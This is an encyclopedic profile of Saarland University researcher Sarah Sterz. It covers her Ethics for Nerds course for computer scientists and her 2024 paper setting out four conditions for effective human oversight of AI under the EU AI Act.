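# Sarah Sterz: Teaching Computer Ethics and Defining Human Oversight of AI at Saarland University

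## Education, research group and current role

Sarah Sterz is a researcher at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, who works on computer ethics and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Sterz has degrees in computer science and philosophy, belongs to Holger Hermanns's computer science group, and is the main lecturer of Ethics for Nerds, an ethics course for computer scientists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), with Sterz as first author, sets out what must be true of a human supervisor for the supervision of an AI system to be effective.

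Human oversight is the supervision of a system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to influence its operation or effects. A recruiter who reviews an AI system's shortlist of job applicants and can overrule it exercises oversight. So does a factory worker who watches a robot with an emergency stop button within reach. Explainability is the degree to which a given person can come to understand a system's workings or outputs. It varies from person to person, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a recruiter. A recruiter who cannot tell why the system rejected an applicant has little basis for deciding whether to overrule it.

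Human oversight of AI is also a legal duty in the European Union. The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The strictest duties for systems on the market apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes how the law divides responsibility for oversight between providers, the companies that develop such systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

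The Act mostly leaves open what "effectively" means. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor at TU Dresden and a co-author of the 2024 paper, summarised the position at a seminar reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. Oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and fit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, and the overseer must be able to step in, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. There are few technical specifications beyond that. A company could therefore appoint a supervisor, document the appointment, and still not know whether the arrangement meets the legal requirements. Sterz and the co-authors wrote their paper to fill this gap.

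In 2024 the European AI Office invited the group to present the paper at a conference in Sweden, according to a Saarland University press release, *Experts formulate “AI ground rules” for human supervision*. In the summer of 2025 Sterz and Markus Langer, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, gave one of the five opening talks at a week-long seminar on oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre that hosts research meetings. The seminar produced a general framework, published as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites the 2024 paper repeatedly, including for its warning that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm without the means to prevent it. Sterz did not co-write the framework. The citations are fair evidence of the 2024 paper's influence, though not on people unconnected with it, since Langer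 and Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers and Hermanns, another co-author of the 2024 paper, is scientific director of Schloss Dagstuhl.

### From student to lecturer

Sterz earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2017 and a master's in philosophy in 2019, both at Saarland University, and also studied for a time in Luxembourg and at St Andrews in Scotland. Christine Prußky interviewed Sterz, then 25, for *Ethics for Nerds*, a magazine piece on ethics teaching in computer science, and wrote that Sterz had taken the course of the same name as a student. Sterz told Prußky it was unacceptable that computer scientists could finish their studies without having heard anything about morality or responsibility. Sterz joined Hermanns's group in July 2019, and Sterz's list of courses taught begins that summer term with Ethics for Nerds.

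The group, the Chair of Dependable Systems and Software, may seem an unusual place for a philosopher. It studies computing systems whose failure would be costly or dangerous, such as those in cars, aircraft and power generation. Much of its work is design-time assurance, which means establishing before a system goes into use that it will have the properties its makers want. One method is model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of a system for any behaviour that violates a stated requirement. The chair's *Research* page on Saarland University's website now lists explainability and safety alongside dependability as properties to assure, and calls the systems "intelligent".

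Hermanns traces the ethics course to work on a large research proposal. Very late in that work, colleagues learned that one of the main applications was to be the "controlled termination of non-cooperating space objects", and nobody could say clearly whether this meant clearing up debris or shooting down satellites. Hermanns was alarmed and asked colleagues what they thought, and those conversations led to the course. It needed people who knew moral philosophy and argumentation theory, and the contact with philosophers then spread from teaching into research. By the time of Prußky's article, computer science students were writing theses with the philosophers, and philosophy students with the computer scientists.

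The group's definition of dependability probably gives a deeper reason too. Saarland University's *Dependable Systems and Software* defines a system as dependable if people can justifiably rely on the service it delivers. Similarly, in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (Hermanns and Steffen, 2025), Hermanns says that trust is largely subjective, so he would rather study trustworthiness as an indicator of when trust is justified. Engineers can measure how often a system fails, but it is partly a moral question how rarely it must fail, and for whom, before people can justifiably rely on it. Someone trained in both fields can at least distinguish this question from the technical one.

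### Doctorate and committee seats

In June 2026, Sterz's personal page at Saarland University listed Sterz as a doctoral student of Hermanns, the main lecturer of Ethics for Nerds, and a member of two ethics committees. The page may be slightly out of date, since its latest course is from the winter term of 2024/25. No later notice of a finished dissertation or a new post was found.

The subject of Sterz's doctorate is unclear. In an article looking back on the summer of 2019, Prußky wrote that Sterz was heading for a doctorate in philosophy. The university's 2024 press release called Sterz a computer scientist and named Hermanns, a professor of computer science, as supervisor, but did not name the subject of the degree. The plan may have changed after Prußky wrote. Employment under Hermanns does not settle the discipline, since Baum spent almost eight years as a research assistant in the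 same group and then earned a doctorate from TU Dortmund with a thesis on consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

Sterz attributes both of her committee seats to her double training. The first is on the Ethical Review Board of the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science, which assesses planned research on human subjects and personal data. Any scientist in the faculty can ask the board for an opinion. The faculty particularly recommends doing so for experiments that could put participants at risk and for studies in which participants are not fully informed about what they are taking part in. Board members are not bound by instructions, and the scientist in charge remains responsible for the project regardless of the board's opinion. Saarland University's *Committees* page lists twenty members, including Hermanns and Baum, for a term that ended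 on 30 September 2026. It is not yet publicly known whether Sterz has a seat in the next term.

The other body, the Commission on the Ethics of Security-Relevant Research, deals instead with the risk that someone outside the project misuses its results. Under its statute, published in Saarland University's *Dienstblatt der Hochschulen des Saarlandes* (2022), researchers should seek advice when a project carries exceptional risks to human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. They must apply to the commission before submitting their grant proposal if a non-civilian funder or partner takes part, or if the work recognisably serves military purposes. A proposal like the one about space objects might well go before the commission today.

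The commission then gives an opinion on whether the project is legally and ethically defensible, if necessary with changes or conditions. It aims for consensus and otherwise votes, with abstentions counting as no. Saarland University's *Contact* page for the commission listed Sterz in May 2026 as the member for the group of students, which is consistent with a doctorate still in progress, though the statute requires every member to have research experience. The commission meets behind closed doors and binds its members to secrecy, so Sterz's views on military research can't be inferred from her membership.

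### Kevin Baum

Kevin Baum, a frequent co-author of Sterz's, has almost the same training, with master's degrees from Saarland University in computer science (2013) and philosophy (2014). Of the eleven publications on Sterz's university page, Baum, Hermanns and Langer each co-wrote six, and Sterz wrote one alone. Baum's CV also lists a German article on the course, joint talks with Sterz, and eight lecture courses and seminars that the two taught together between 2019 and 2023, sometimes with others. No one else has both written as much and taught as wide a range of courses with Sterz.

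Baum worked in Hermanns's group from February 2015 to the end of 2022, and also held a post at the university's chair for practical philosophy. In January 2023 Baum moved to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which has a site in Saarbrücken, as deputy head of a new research department, Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling. The move affected Sterz's job. Baum is last listed as a co-teacher of Ethics for Nerds in the summer of 2023, and from 2024 the course list has only Sterz and Hermanns.

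On 1 December 2023, Baum also became head of CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, according to DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre*. In news from May 2026, CERTAIN described him as a researcher and member of its Executive Board but did not call him its head. His role may have changed, or CERTAIN may just have worded it differently.

### CPEC, EIS and CERTAIN

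Most of this work has developed around three research ventures in and around Saarbrücken. Sterz's connection to them varies, and the evidence does not show that she is a member of all three.

The closest tie is to CPEC, the Center for Perspicuous Computing, a collaborative research centre that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds under the number TRR 248. Perspicuity covers properties such as transparency, traceability and explainability. The centre's premise is that software is used in more and more decisions about people, while people are becoming less able to understand and control it. Its researchers look for ways to build systems that people can understand. CPEC began in January 2019, has about 80 researchers, some 50 of them doctoral students, and is funded through 2026. Hermanns is its spokesperson, and Saarland University's *2019-2026* project page puts the total funding at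 about 25 million euros. The centre works mainly in computer science, but DFG's *TRR 248* record also lists it under the humanities and the social and behavioural sciences.

The CPEC project "Perspicuity and Societal Risk" is very close to Sterz's subject. In it, researchers from Saarland University and TU Dresden bring law and ethics into the centre's technical work. Hermanns heads the project and Baum is its contact. The researchers study oversight both while a system is running and afterwards, when someone inspects what it did. According to TU Dresden, this research is needed because the exact relation between the technical foundations and the legal obligations remains unclear, even though ethics guidelines and draft laws around the world agree that human oversight reduces risk and that perspicuity makes oversight possible. The university's press release says that Sterz and colleagues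 produced their 2024 oversight paper as part of CPEC, but this does not show what position, if any, Sterz holds there.

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) is an interdisciplinary project on explainability funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, which also published Prußky's article. Baum worked on it from 2018, holding posts in both computer science and philosophy, and presented it at Cambridge in 2019 with the philosophers Lena Kästner and Eva Schmidt. Sterz's visible connection to EIS is through co-authors. In 2021 Sterz wrote a paper on trust and explainability with Kästner, Langer and three others, and Sterz has often written with Baum. These co-authorships suggest shared ideas, but they are weak evidence that Sterz was on the project's staff.

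CERTAIN, a consortium of several partners that is legally part of DFKI, is younger and closer to industry. It opened on 19 September 2023 with money from the European Regional Development Fund through the toCERTAIN project. According to DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023) announcement, it aims to develop technologies that guarantee that an AI system performs as its designers intended, by ethical as well as functional standards, and to work towards certificates or seals of quality that a buyer could rely on. Its scientific director, the computer scientist Philipp Slusallek, argued at the launch that the ethics of AI software can be discussed meaningfully only on the basis of such guarantees. Work in Sterz's field follows a rather different order, because human oversight matters most where such guarantees are not available.

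Sterz's direct link to CERTAIN is a public event, the 2nd Trusted AI Day in Saarbrücken on 5 February 2026, where the organisers put Sterz on a panel titled "Trusted AI – Deep Dive". The other panellists came from the research institutes Fraunhofer IAIS and TNO, the car-parts manufacturer ZF and the European Trustworthy AI Association. The programme, CERTAIN's *2nd Trusted AI Day*, describes Sterz as a researcher at Saarland University who works on human oversight under the AI Act and on how to teach ethics effectively to computer science students. It does not mention a post at CERTAIN. CERTAIN's *Recap of “2nd Trusted AI Day* covers the keynotes and quotes Slusallek and a state minister, but does not report what any panellist said.

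## The course Ethics for Nerds

Ethics for Nerds teaches moral philosophy and argumentation to computer science students at Saarland University. It is an elective open to students of all subjects and is worth 6 ECTS credits, about a fifth of a full-time semester. Hermanns started the course after his alarm over the "non-cooperating space objects" led to discussions among colleagues.

The course began in 2015 according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Awarded the “University Pearl”*, but in 2016 according to Baum and Sterz's paper *Ethics for Nerds* (2022). The two dates probably refer to different formats. Baum (2024) lists a proseminar, a small introductory class, that he and Hermanns taught as "Ethik für Nerds" in summer 2015, and a lecture course under the English title from summer 2016. According to an early course page, the organisers capped the class at 60. By 2022, Baum and Sterz were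 planning for several hundred participants a year.

Sterz took the course as a student, was a contact person for its tutorials in 2018, and taught it from 2019. The 2019 classes ran over just three weeks in September. Sterz dropped superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from the exam because of a strike by local bus drivers (Sterz, 2020).

In the winter of 2024/25 Sterz replaced the weekly lecture with an "inverted classroom". Students now read a chapter of a script at home and spend the class on exercises, quizzes and discussion. The latest run was in summer 2026. In July Sterz (2026) apologised to students for late feedback and explained that the course had reached its "absolute capacity limits". Sterz announced the final grades on 22 October 2026.

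### The Hochschulperle award

In January 2019 the Stifterverband, a German donors' association for science and higher education, named the course its *Hochschulperle* ("university pearl") of the month. The jury praised the course's important topic and catchy title. The award made the course eligible for the annual prize, which the public decided in a 24-hour text-message vote. Baum and Sterz asked supporters to pass on the call to vote.

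Saarland University and the Technical University of Kaiserslautern were nearly tied when the vote counter broke down under a record 6,756 votes. The Stifterverband therefore gave both universities the 2019 prize, with 2,000 euros each, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture “Ethics for Nerds” at Saarland University wins “Hochschulperle” 2019*. Kaiserslautern's entry was a project called "Game of TUK".

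### Sterz's other courses

Most of Sterz's other teaching is closely related to Ethics for Nerds. From 2021 to 2023, Sterz taught an online computer ethics course, initially for law students specialising in information technology. Baum co-taught it for the first two years. According to Saarland University's *Course Information (english)*, the course reused videos from Ethics for Nerds in 2022. Sterz also co-taught a seminar, AI for the Social Good, in 2023. In 2024, Baum listed another online course with Sterz, Practical AI Ethics, as in preparation.

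Doctoral students can take the three-day *Ethics for Nerds: PhD Edition* at the International Max Planck Research School on Trustworthy Computing. Participants alternate between acting as a researcher and as a reviewer who examines the research for ethical problems.

### Reasons and goals

The 2022 paper gives three reasons for teaching ethics to computer scientists. One is that it should lead to better consequences, because computer scientists have enormous influence, and those who can recognise a moral problem and compare the options will more often choose well. Baum and Sterz borrow from decision theory the idea that the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the best choice one can make. In this sense, learning that a hiring program disadvantages older applicants has moral value if it leads the developer to change the program, but no value if the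 developer would have released the same program anyway.

Another reason is that professional codes require moral judgement. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, states that its code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and requires members to obey rules unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise. Readers need practice in moral judgement to tell when a justification is compelling, and the code does not teach this skill.

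The remaining reason concerns responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could at least suspect it might happen and could assess it. Baum and Sterz argue that computer scientists who never learned to do this may bear less responsibility than they should.

They derive three goals from these reasons. Students should be able to recognise moral problems in their work. They should have the tools to solve them, or know where to look for help. They should still have these skills many years later, without studying ethics again.

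### What students learn and do

The first two of the course's four parts cover ethics and argumentation theory. Students learn about consequentialism, Kant's ethics of duty, virtue ethics (which centres on good character) and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Scanlon holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that permits it.

For the 2019 class, Sterz turned a simplified version of this into a proof by contradiction. To prove an act wrong, one first assumes that some set of principles permits it and that nobody can reasonably reject those principles. One then finds the person on whom permitting the act places the greatest burden, and shows that nobody would bear a greater burden if the act were forbidden. That person can therefore reasonably reject the principles, which contradicts the assumption, so the act is wrong. Computer scientists know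 this form of argument well, though Sterz told the students that philosophers would want to fill in a good deal.

In the third part, students apply these tools to current topics such as surveillance, machine learning and filter algorithms. A short last part covers the longer-term topics of robot ethics and superintelligence.

In the format Baum and Sterz describe, the course had fifteen weekly 90-minute lectures, voluntary exercises with sample solutions, and assignments that students had to complete before they could take the exam. Students also wrote a term paper that took a moral position on a topical question and defended it against likely objections. The exam determined most of the grade. During the pandemic, the team replaced the lectures with 58 videos totaling more than 18 hours.

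By 2024, students qualified for the exam mainly through a project. Saarland University's *The ERB-Project* describes the 2026 version, in which groups of four or five students act as an ethics review board, like the one Sterz sits on but smaller. The board must decide whether a fictional company should build a smartphone called ELSIE, and on what conditions. The company's product document contains no lies, but the students can't assume that the company has noticed every moral problem. They must pass all seven phases of the project. According to Saarland University's *General Course Information*, the grade depends only on the exam, to which students may bring a sheet of notes and printouts of their own chapter summaries.

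### How to teach computer scientists

Baum and Sterz describe four challenges. Computer science students are good at logic and like to solve problems, but they can be too hasty with philosophical ones. Some think philosophy is just an exchange of unsubstantiated opinions and doubt that philosophers understand what a computer scientist does. The skills have to last, since most students will never take another ethics course. The teaching also has to work for several hundred people at once.

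Much of their advice follows from the students' strengths. Students learn to write arguments in "normal form", a numbered table that makes every premise and inference explicit. They also learn the principle of charity, which is to interpret an opponent's argument in its strongest form before attacking it. Lecturers grade the quality of an argument and ignore which side it takes.

Baum and Sterz advise against making students read original philosophical texts, which they found often unnecessary and even counterproductive. They found exercises and real cases a better use of the time. They think a philosopher with some knowledge of computer science will on average teach the course better than a computer scientist with a limited background in philosophy. They base this advice on six years of their own experience and did not compare different versions of the course. Both have degrees in both subjects,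 so they had no direct experience of teaching it with a degree in only one.

Writing a valid argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, is hard even for students with training in logic. In 2024 students had to write one in the fourth phase of the project, and Sterz (2024) reported that 38.3% passed at the first attempt. In 2026 only a third passed that phase at the first attempt. Over 90% passed after revision, though Sterz warned that the marking had been as lenient as possible.

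The third and fourth challenges conflict here, because students need individual correction to acquire the skill, and this much revision in a class of several hundred takes a lot of tutors' time. Software may eventually help a little. Svenja Omlor, one of the tutors, wrote a program for a bachelor's thesis that checks whether arguments are valid, but it handles only propositional logic, the simplest kind, and only in English.

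### The responsibility argument in normal form

Baum and Sterz present their argument from responsibility in ordinary prose. In normal form it might run as follows:

1. Computer scientists ought to bear full moral responsibility for serious harm that their work causes.
2. A person bears full moral responsibility for a harm only if that person is able to foresee it as a possibility and to recognise it as morally bad.
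3. Computer scientists without ethics education are unable to do this for serious harm that their work causes.
4. So computer scientists without ethics education do not bear full moral responsibility for such harm. (From 2 and 3)
5. If people ought to bear a responsibility, and do not bear it without a certain education, they ought to receive that education.
6. So computer scientists ought to receive ethics education. (From 1, 4 and 5)

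The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is too strong as a claim about everyone, since some people learn to judge such harms without a course. Premise 2 has a deeper problem, because people can be to blame for ignorance they could have avoided. Suppose a developer releases a hiring program without checking how it treats older applicants, and it rejects nearly all of them. The developer may have had no idea this could happen, but most of us would still blame them if a check would have taken an afternoon.

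One could repair premise 2 by adding "or could reasonably have been expected to acquire this ability". But then step 4 no longer follows, because a graduate without ethics education may have had every opportunity to get it. Saarbrücken offers an elective for this purpose, and a student who skipped it can't plead ignorance so easily. The repaired argument is therefore a good reason to offer the course, though a weaker one to require it.

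Baum and Sterz could reply that it is hard to blame people for not looking into something they had no reason to think about. A student who has never heard that programming raises moral questions may see no reason to choose an ethics course over one on compilers. If so, every student needs some ethics teaching before the rest can be optional. This is a better argument for a short compulsory introduction than for a compulsory semester.

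### Should ethics be compulsory?

Sterz's complaint that computer scientists can graduate without hearing anything about morality or responsibility is mainly about students who would never choose such a course. Hermanns told Prußky that the course was perhaps popular and successful because attendance was voluntary, and that forcing students to take part might be counterproductive. He could well imagine a compulsory ethics course for computer scientists, but did not know which existing compulsory material it should replace.

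Others in Prußky's article disagreed about who should teach ethics and how much. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who heads the German parliament's technology assessment office, warned that teaching without a direct link to the students' subject can easily backfire. He wanted ethicists and philosophers to contribute to engineering and computer science courses where the topic calls for it. Michael Sommer, who chaired the national association of humanities faculties, said that only philosophers with chairs in those faculties have the necessary expertise, so universities would need more ethics professorships. His own members would have gained from this, but he could still be right about the expertise. Martina Schraudner, from the board of the engineering academy acatech, wanted students to get some ethical guidelines and a sense of when to consult other disciplines, but certainly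 not "a second degree in philosophy for all".

The German Informatics Society has recommended since 2016 that every pure computer science programme include ethics, but it can't enforce this. International guidelines have since moved closer to Grunwald's position. According to *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, their 2023 version added topics in society, ethics and professionalism to every substantive area of computer science.

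Money and time may matter more here than principle. When Prußky wrote, professors such as Hermanns were paying for Ethics for Nerds from their own chairs' funds, and by 2026 the team could barely handle the number of students who took the course voluntarily. Short ethics units inside other courses would cost less and would address Sterz's complaint as worded. But they would leave little time for the repeated practice that most students evidently need before they can write a valid argument.

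### Does it work?

Students seem to like the course. Baum and Sterz report excellent evaluations but give no figures. The annual award is weak further evidence, since it mostly reflected how many supporters two universities could mobilise in a day.

Exam results are better evidence of skill. Before the main exam in the winter of 2024/25, Sterz told students, "We test for skills, not for opinions." Roughly 75% passed (Sterz, 2025). But the pass rate does not show how much of the skill students had before the course, or how much they will keep.

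In April 2024, Sterz invited students to join a study of the course's effects, and the last part followed in October. Another survey, in the winter of 2024/25, was also for Sterz's doctoral project, which suggests that the dissertation deals at least partly with ethics teaching. Sterz does not appear to have published results from either. Even a clear improvement between April and October would not show whether the course meets its third goal, which is to teach skills that last for many years. The first lecture students took the course a decade ago, so a long-term follow-up is now possible. It would have to account for the students' prior interest, since those who choose an ethics elective probably cared more about ethics to begin with.

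Research on other courses also leaves open whether ethics teaching improves students' reasoning years later. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), students who had taken computing ethics scored higher on personal effectiveness and system responsiveness, two parts of a questionnaire on critical attitudes to computing. They also scored higher on techno-solutionism, the tendency to see technology as the answer to social problems. These are correlations between training and attitudes, not measurements of later reasoning. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) lists as an open question whether ethics teaching in theoretical computer science carries over even to students' later technical courses.

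The most worrying evidence comes from *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States looked for jobs. They had received some ethics education, and many could say what troubled them about an employer. But they often justified acting against their own moral views because they wanted the money or thought unethical workplaces were unavoidable. They may all have had the skills that Ethics for Nerds teaches. If its graduates behave the same way, the course could meet all three of its goals and still do little to bring about the better consequences that Baum and Sterz give as a reason for teaching it.

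## When human oversight of AI is effective

Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight should be useful, so its effectiveness depends on how well it achieves its objectives. They take the main objective to be reducing risk, which matches the aim that Article 14 of the AI Act sets for oversight. They accept that one could build a different account around accuracy, human autonomy or liability.

The seven authors work in computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. Sterz led the team, according to Saarland University's *Paper on Effective Human Oversight accepted for ACM FAccT* (2024), which describes the problem as telling effective oversight apart from oversight in name only.

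### The four conditions

Suppose a company uses an AI system to score job applications and rejects everyone below a certain score. The system gives low scores to people with gaps in their careers, many of whom took time off to raise children. A recruiter serves as the oversight person, whose job is to catch such errors. According to Sterz and co-authors, the recruiter is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

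Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the recruiter spots an unfair rejection and clicks "override", but the button doesn't work and the rejection email goes out anyway. The authors call this a "pseudo-option". The recruiter also lacks causal power if the button works but the hiring department ignores whatever the recruiter enters. If the only way to stop the error is to halt the whole hiring round, the recruiter still has causal power, even though the option is unattractive.

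Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it. This knowledge can be imperfect as long as it is enough to reduce the risk. Now the button works, but the system shows only a score of 43 out of 100 and no reasons. The recruiter can overrule any rejection but doesn't know which ones to overrule. An explanation of the score would help, but it may not be enough, because recognising some risks requires social or cultural knowledge. A recruiter who doesn't know why people have career gaps could read an accurate explanation and see nothing wrong.

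Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz gave Saarland University the example of a recruiter who has sifted through 200 applications in a day and might make mistakes with the 201st. The recruiter has a working button and good explanations but can no longer concentrate. Alcohol, lack of sleep, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders can have the same effect.

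Having fitting intentions here means wanting to reduce risks with due regard to other people's interests. A recruiter who is alert, well informed and able to intervene may also be prejudiced against mothers. Such a recruiter would leave mothers' low scores unchanged, or use the override to reject mothers whom the system had let through. Sterz's example was supervillains, who would be unfit to supervise AI systems even if they met the other three conditions. Unmotivated staff are a more common problem. Like many of the job-seekers in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, an oversight person may see what is wrong and go along with it anyway.

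The authors treat competence as an aid to meeting the four conditions rather than as a fifth condition, because they think a competent person is more likely to know enough, stay in control and use the available powers well.

### How much is sufficient?

The definitions require "sufficient" knowledge and a "sufficient" causal connection without saying how much that is. Sterz and the co-authors say this vagueness is intentional, because an arrangement that is good enough in one setting may not be in another. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough if the oversight person can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, so calling a person effective means that the person is effective enough for the context, and the co-authors don't specify how much is enough.

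This is a real drawback, since a company needs to know the threshold to comply with the law. But it is hard to see how a general definition could supply one. Missing one bad score in fifty may be tolerable if the system only sorts applications by department, but not if it rejects people. According to Langer and colleagues, a working group on legal challenges at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar noted that any threshold of sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement and that legal criteria alone cannot determine effectiveness. The company can use the four conditions to decide what to check, but someone still has to decide when the result is good enough and defend that decision.

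### Responsibility plus fitting intentions

The authors summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This follows from their definition of responsibility, under which a person is morally responsible for something if and only if the person has the power to affect it (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), and can decide on an action and carry it through (self-control).

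The quality of the formula therefore depends on the definition of responsibility. That definition is fairly standard, since most philosophical accounts include a causal connection, knowledge and some form of autonomy. It also gives a plausible result in the case of the 201st application. If exhaustion has removed the recruiter's self-control, the recruiter is not responsible for missing the error, but a manager who set the daily quota, knew what effect it would have and could have lowered it is responsible. If both had met the conditions, both would be responsible, because the authors allow shared responsibility for the same risk. They warn against treating the definition as a legal one.

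The definition has trouble with people who impair their own self-control. Suppose the recruiter gets drunk at lunch and spends the afternoon approving unfair rejections without checking them. The recruiter lacks self-control, so by the definition the recruiter is not responsible for those rejections, which few of us would accept. If we hold the recruiter responsible because of the earlier decision to drink, then the formula is false, because a drunk recruiter who means well is responsible and has fitting intentions but is still useless as an oversight person. To save the formula, we have to count only the responsibility that rests on what a person can know and do at the time. That is probably the intended meaning, but then the formula can't settle whom to blame afterwards.

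### Luck and evidence

A recruiter who meets all four conditions can still fail, for example if the system justifies a low score with a false explanation that would fool any reasonable person. A recruiter who is half asleep might overrule a rejection at random and happen to be right. If oversight is effective when it reduces risk, it seems odd to call the first recruiter effective and the second ineffective.

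The authors have a good answer to such one-off cases. They are interested in when a person can reliably reduce risks, and one lucky click is no reason to expect another. Systematic luck is harder to dismiss, because a recruiter with an irrational preference for parents would reliably correct this system's error, though for a bad reason. The authors could reply that this recruiter creates a new risk for applicants without children. That is true, but whether the new risk is greater than the old one is an empirical question, and the "if and only if" definition applies whatever the answer is. It seems better to treat the four conditions as reasons to expect oversight to work than as a definition of effective oversight.

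Four of the authors, Sterz, Baum, Langer and Lauber-Rönsberg, have since moved in this direction as members of a six-person Dagstuhl working group on the concept of oversight. Langer and colleagues report that the group held oversight to be effective only when it sufficiently reduces the risks, and that it described the four conditions as "key factors" that shape effectiveness. On this view, the result determines whether oversight is effective, and the conditions help explain that result.

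The abstract of Sterz and Langer's talk at the same seminar lists only three conditions, merging causal power and self-control into "control and power". The dead button and the tired recruiter both still count as failures. But the original list is more useful to the company because it separates the button problem, which needs an engineer, from the fatigue problem, which needs a better schedule.

Even a correct list of conditions would be of limited use if people seldom met them. The researcher Ben Green studied 41 policy documents on human oversight and found little evidence that people can do what such policies expect of them. People rely too heavily on a system's outputs and miss its errors, or trust it too little and overrule it when it is right. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the irony that companies often introduce these systems to improve on human judgement and then appoint the same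 humans to supervise them. Green wants evidence that people can oversee AI systems before anyone requires them to.

The authors reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, people caught the errors of automated systems. In another line of research, the system produces a set of possible answers that very likely includes the correct one, and passes the case to a person only if the set contains more than one answer. On certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to choose from such a shortlist.

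None of this refutes Green, but the account can hold even if he is right that nearly all existing oversight fails. The four conditions would then help to explain the failures. His demand for evidence also addresses a gap in the account, because the company can't learn from a definition whether its recruiter will notice the career gaps. The company could test this by planting some unfair scores and counting how many the recruiter catches.

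### What helps and what gets in the way

The 2024 paper lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and groups them under the technical design of the system, the person overseeing it and the working environment. A table shows which of the four conditions each factor usually affects.

On the technical side, a tool can select which outputs a person should review. If it sets aside the applications that the system obviously scored fairly, the recruiter can spend more time on the rest. The fairness monitor that several of the authors developed is meant to be used this way.

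The main individual factor that works against oversight is probably automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It is especially likely when the system is good, because paying attention to something else is then rational. A recruiter who oversees a hiring system could therefore become less attentive as the system becomes more accurate.

The working environment can give the recruiter conflicting duties. Suppose the recruiter must correct unfair scores but also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the recruiter has a reason not to correct it. Accountability can help or hinder oversight. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but a recruiter who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

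Some of these links rest on established psychology, but others are hypotheses. The authors say that the condition a factor affects can depend on context, and that parts of the table need considerable empirical research.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14(4) lists five things that a provider must enable the oversight person to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues match these to their own conditions for effective oversight as follows.

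| Article 14(4) | What the oversight person must be able to do | Matching conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
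| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Causal power, self-control |

Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the Act, because it regulates people's actions rather than their motives. The authors point out that its heavy penalties give companies a strong incentive to comply. Even so, a trained recruiter who has a working override but is prejudiced against mothers could satisfy all five points of Article 14(4), though anti-discrimination law might still apply.

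The authors also criticise how the list is put together. It places something as concrete as a stop button next to something as open as understanding a system's limits. The only bias it mentions is automation bias, and it leaves out exhaustion and motivation. It covers the system's output but not its input, so it doesn't address whether the recruiter knows what information the score is based on.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but a company that follows them gains only a presumption that it complies. A court may still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. The authors fear that, with so little guidance in the law, standards bodies will write standards that fail in court, and they offer the four conditions to both these bodies and judges. They admit that their own account is also abstract and vague. Its main advantage over the Act is its order, because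 someone who works through the four conditions is more likely to notice that the list leaves out inputs.

The authors analysed the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, before the Act's final adoption. Under the adopted Act, Article 14 would apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check which date is in force.

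### Reception

Within months of the paper's publication, the European AI Office issued an invitation to present it in Sweden. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also cites the 2024 paper when defining human oversight in a paper on automated decision-making (EDPS 2025), but its definition is stricter. Sterz and the co-authors wrote that an oversight person "typically" has the authority to influence the system, whereas the EDPS definition requires the ability to intervene. A recruiter whose override button doesn't work is therefore exercising ineffective oversight under the first definition, but no oversight under the second.

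In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience, in four groups of three, to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every test themselves and comparing their results with the system's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and later suggested checking only some tests, such as those of students who had narrowly failed. When they designed their own interfaces, some left out the button for accepting each grade because it tempted them to mark the tests again themselves.

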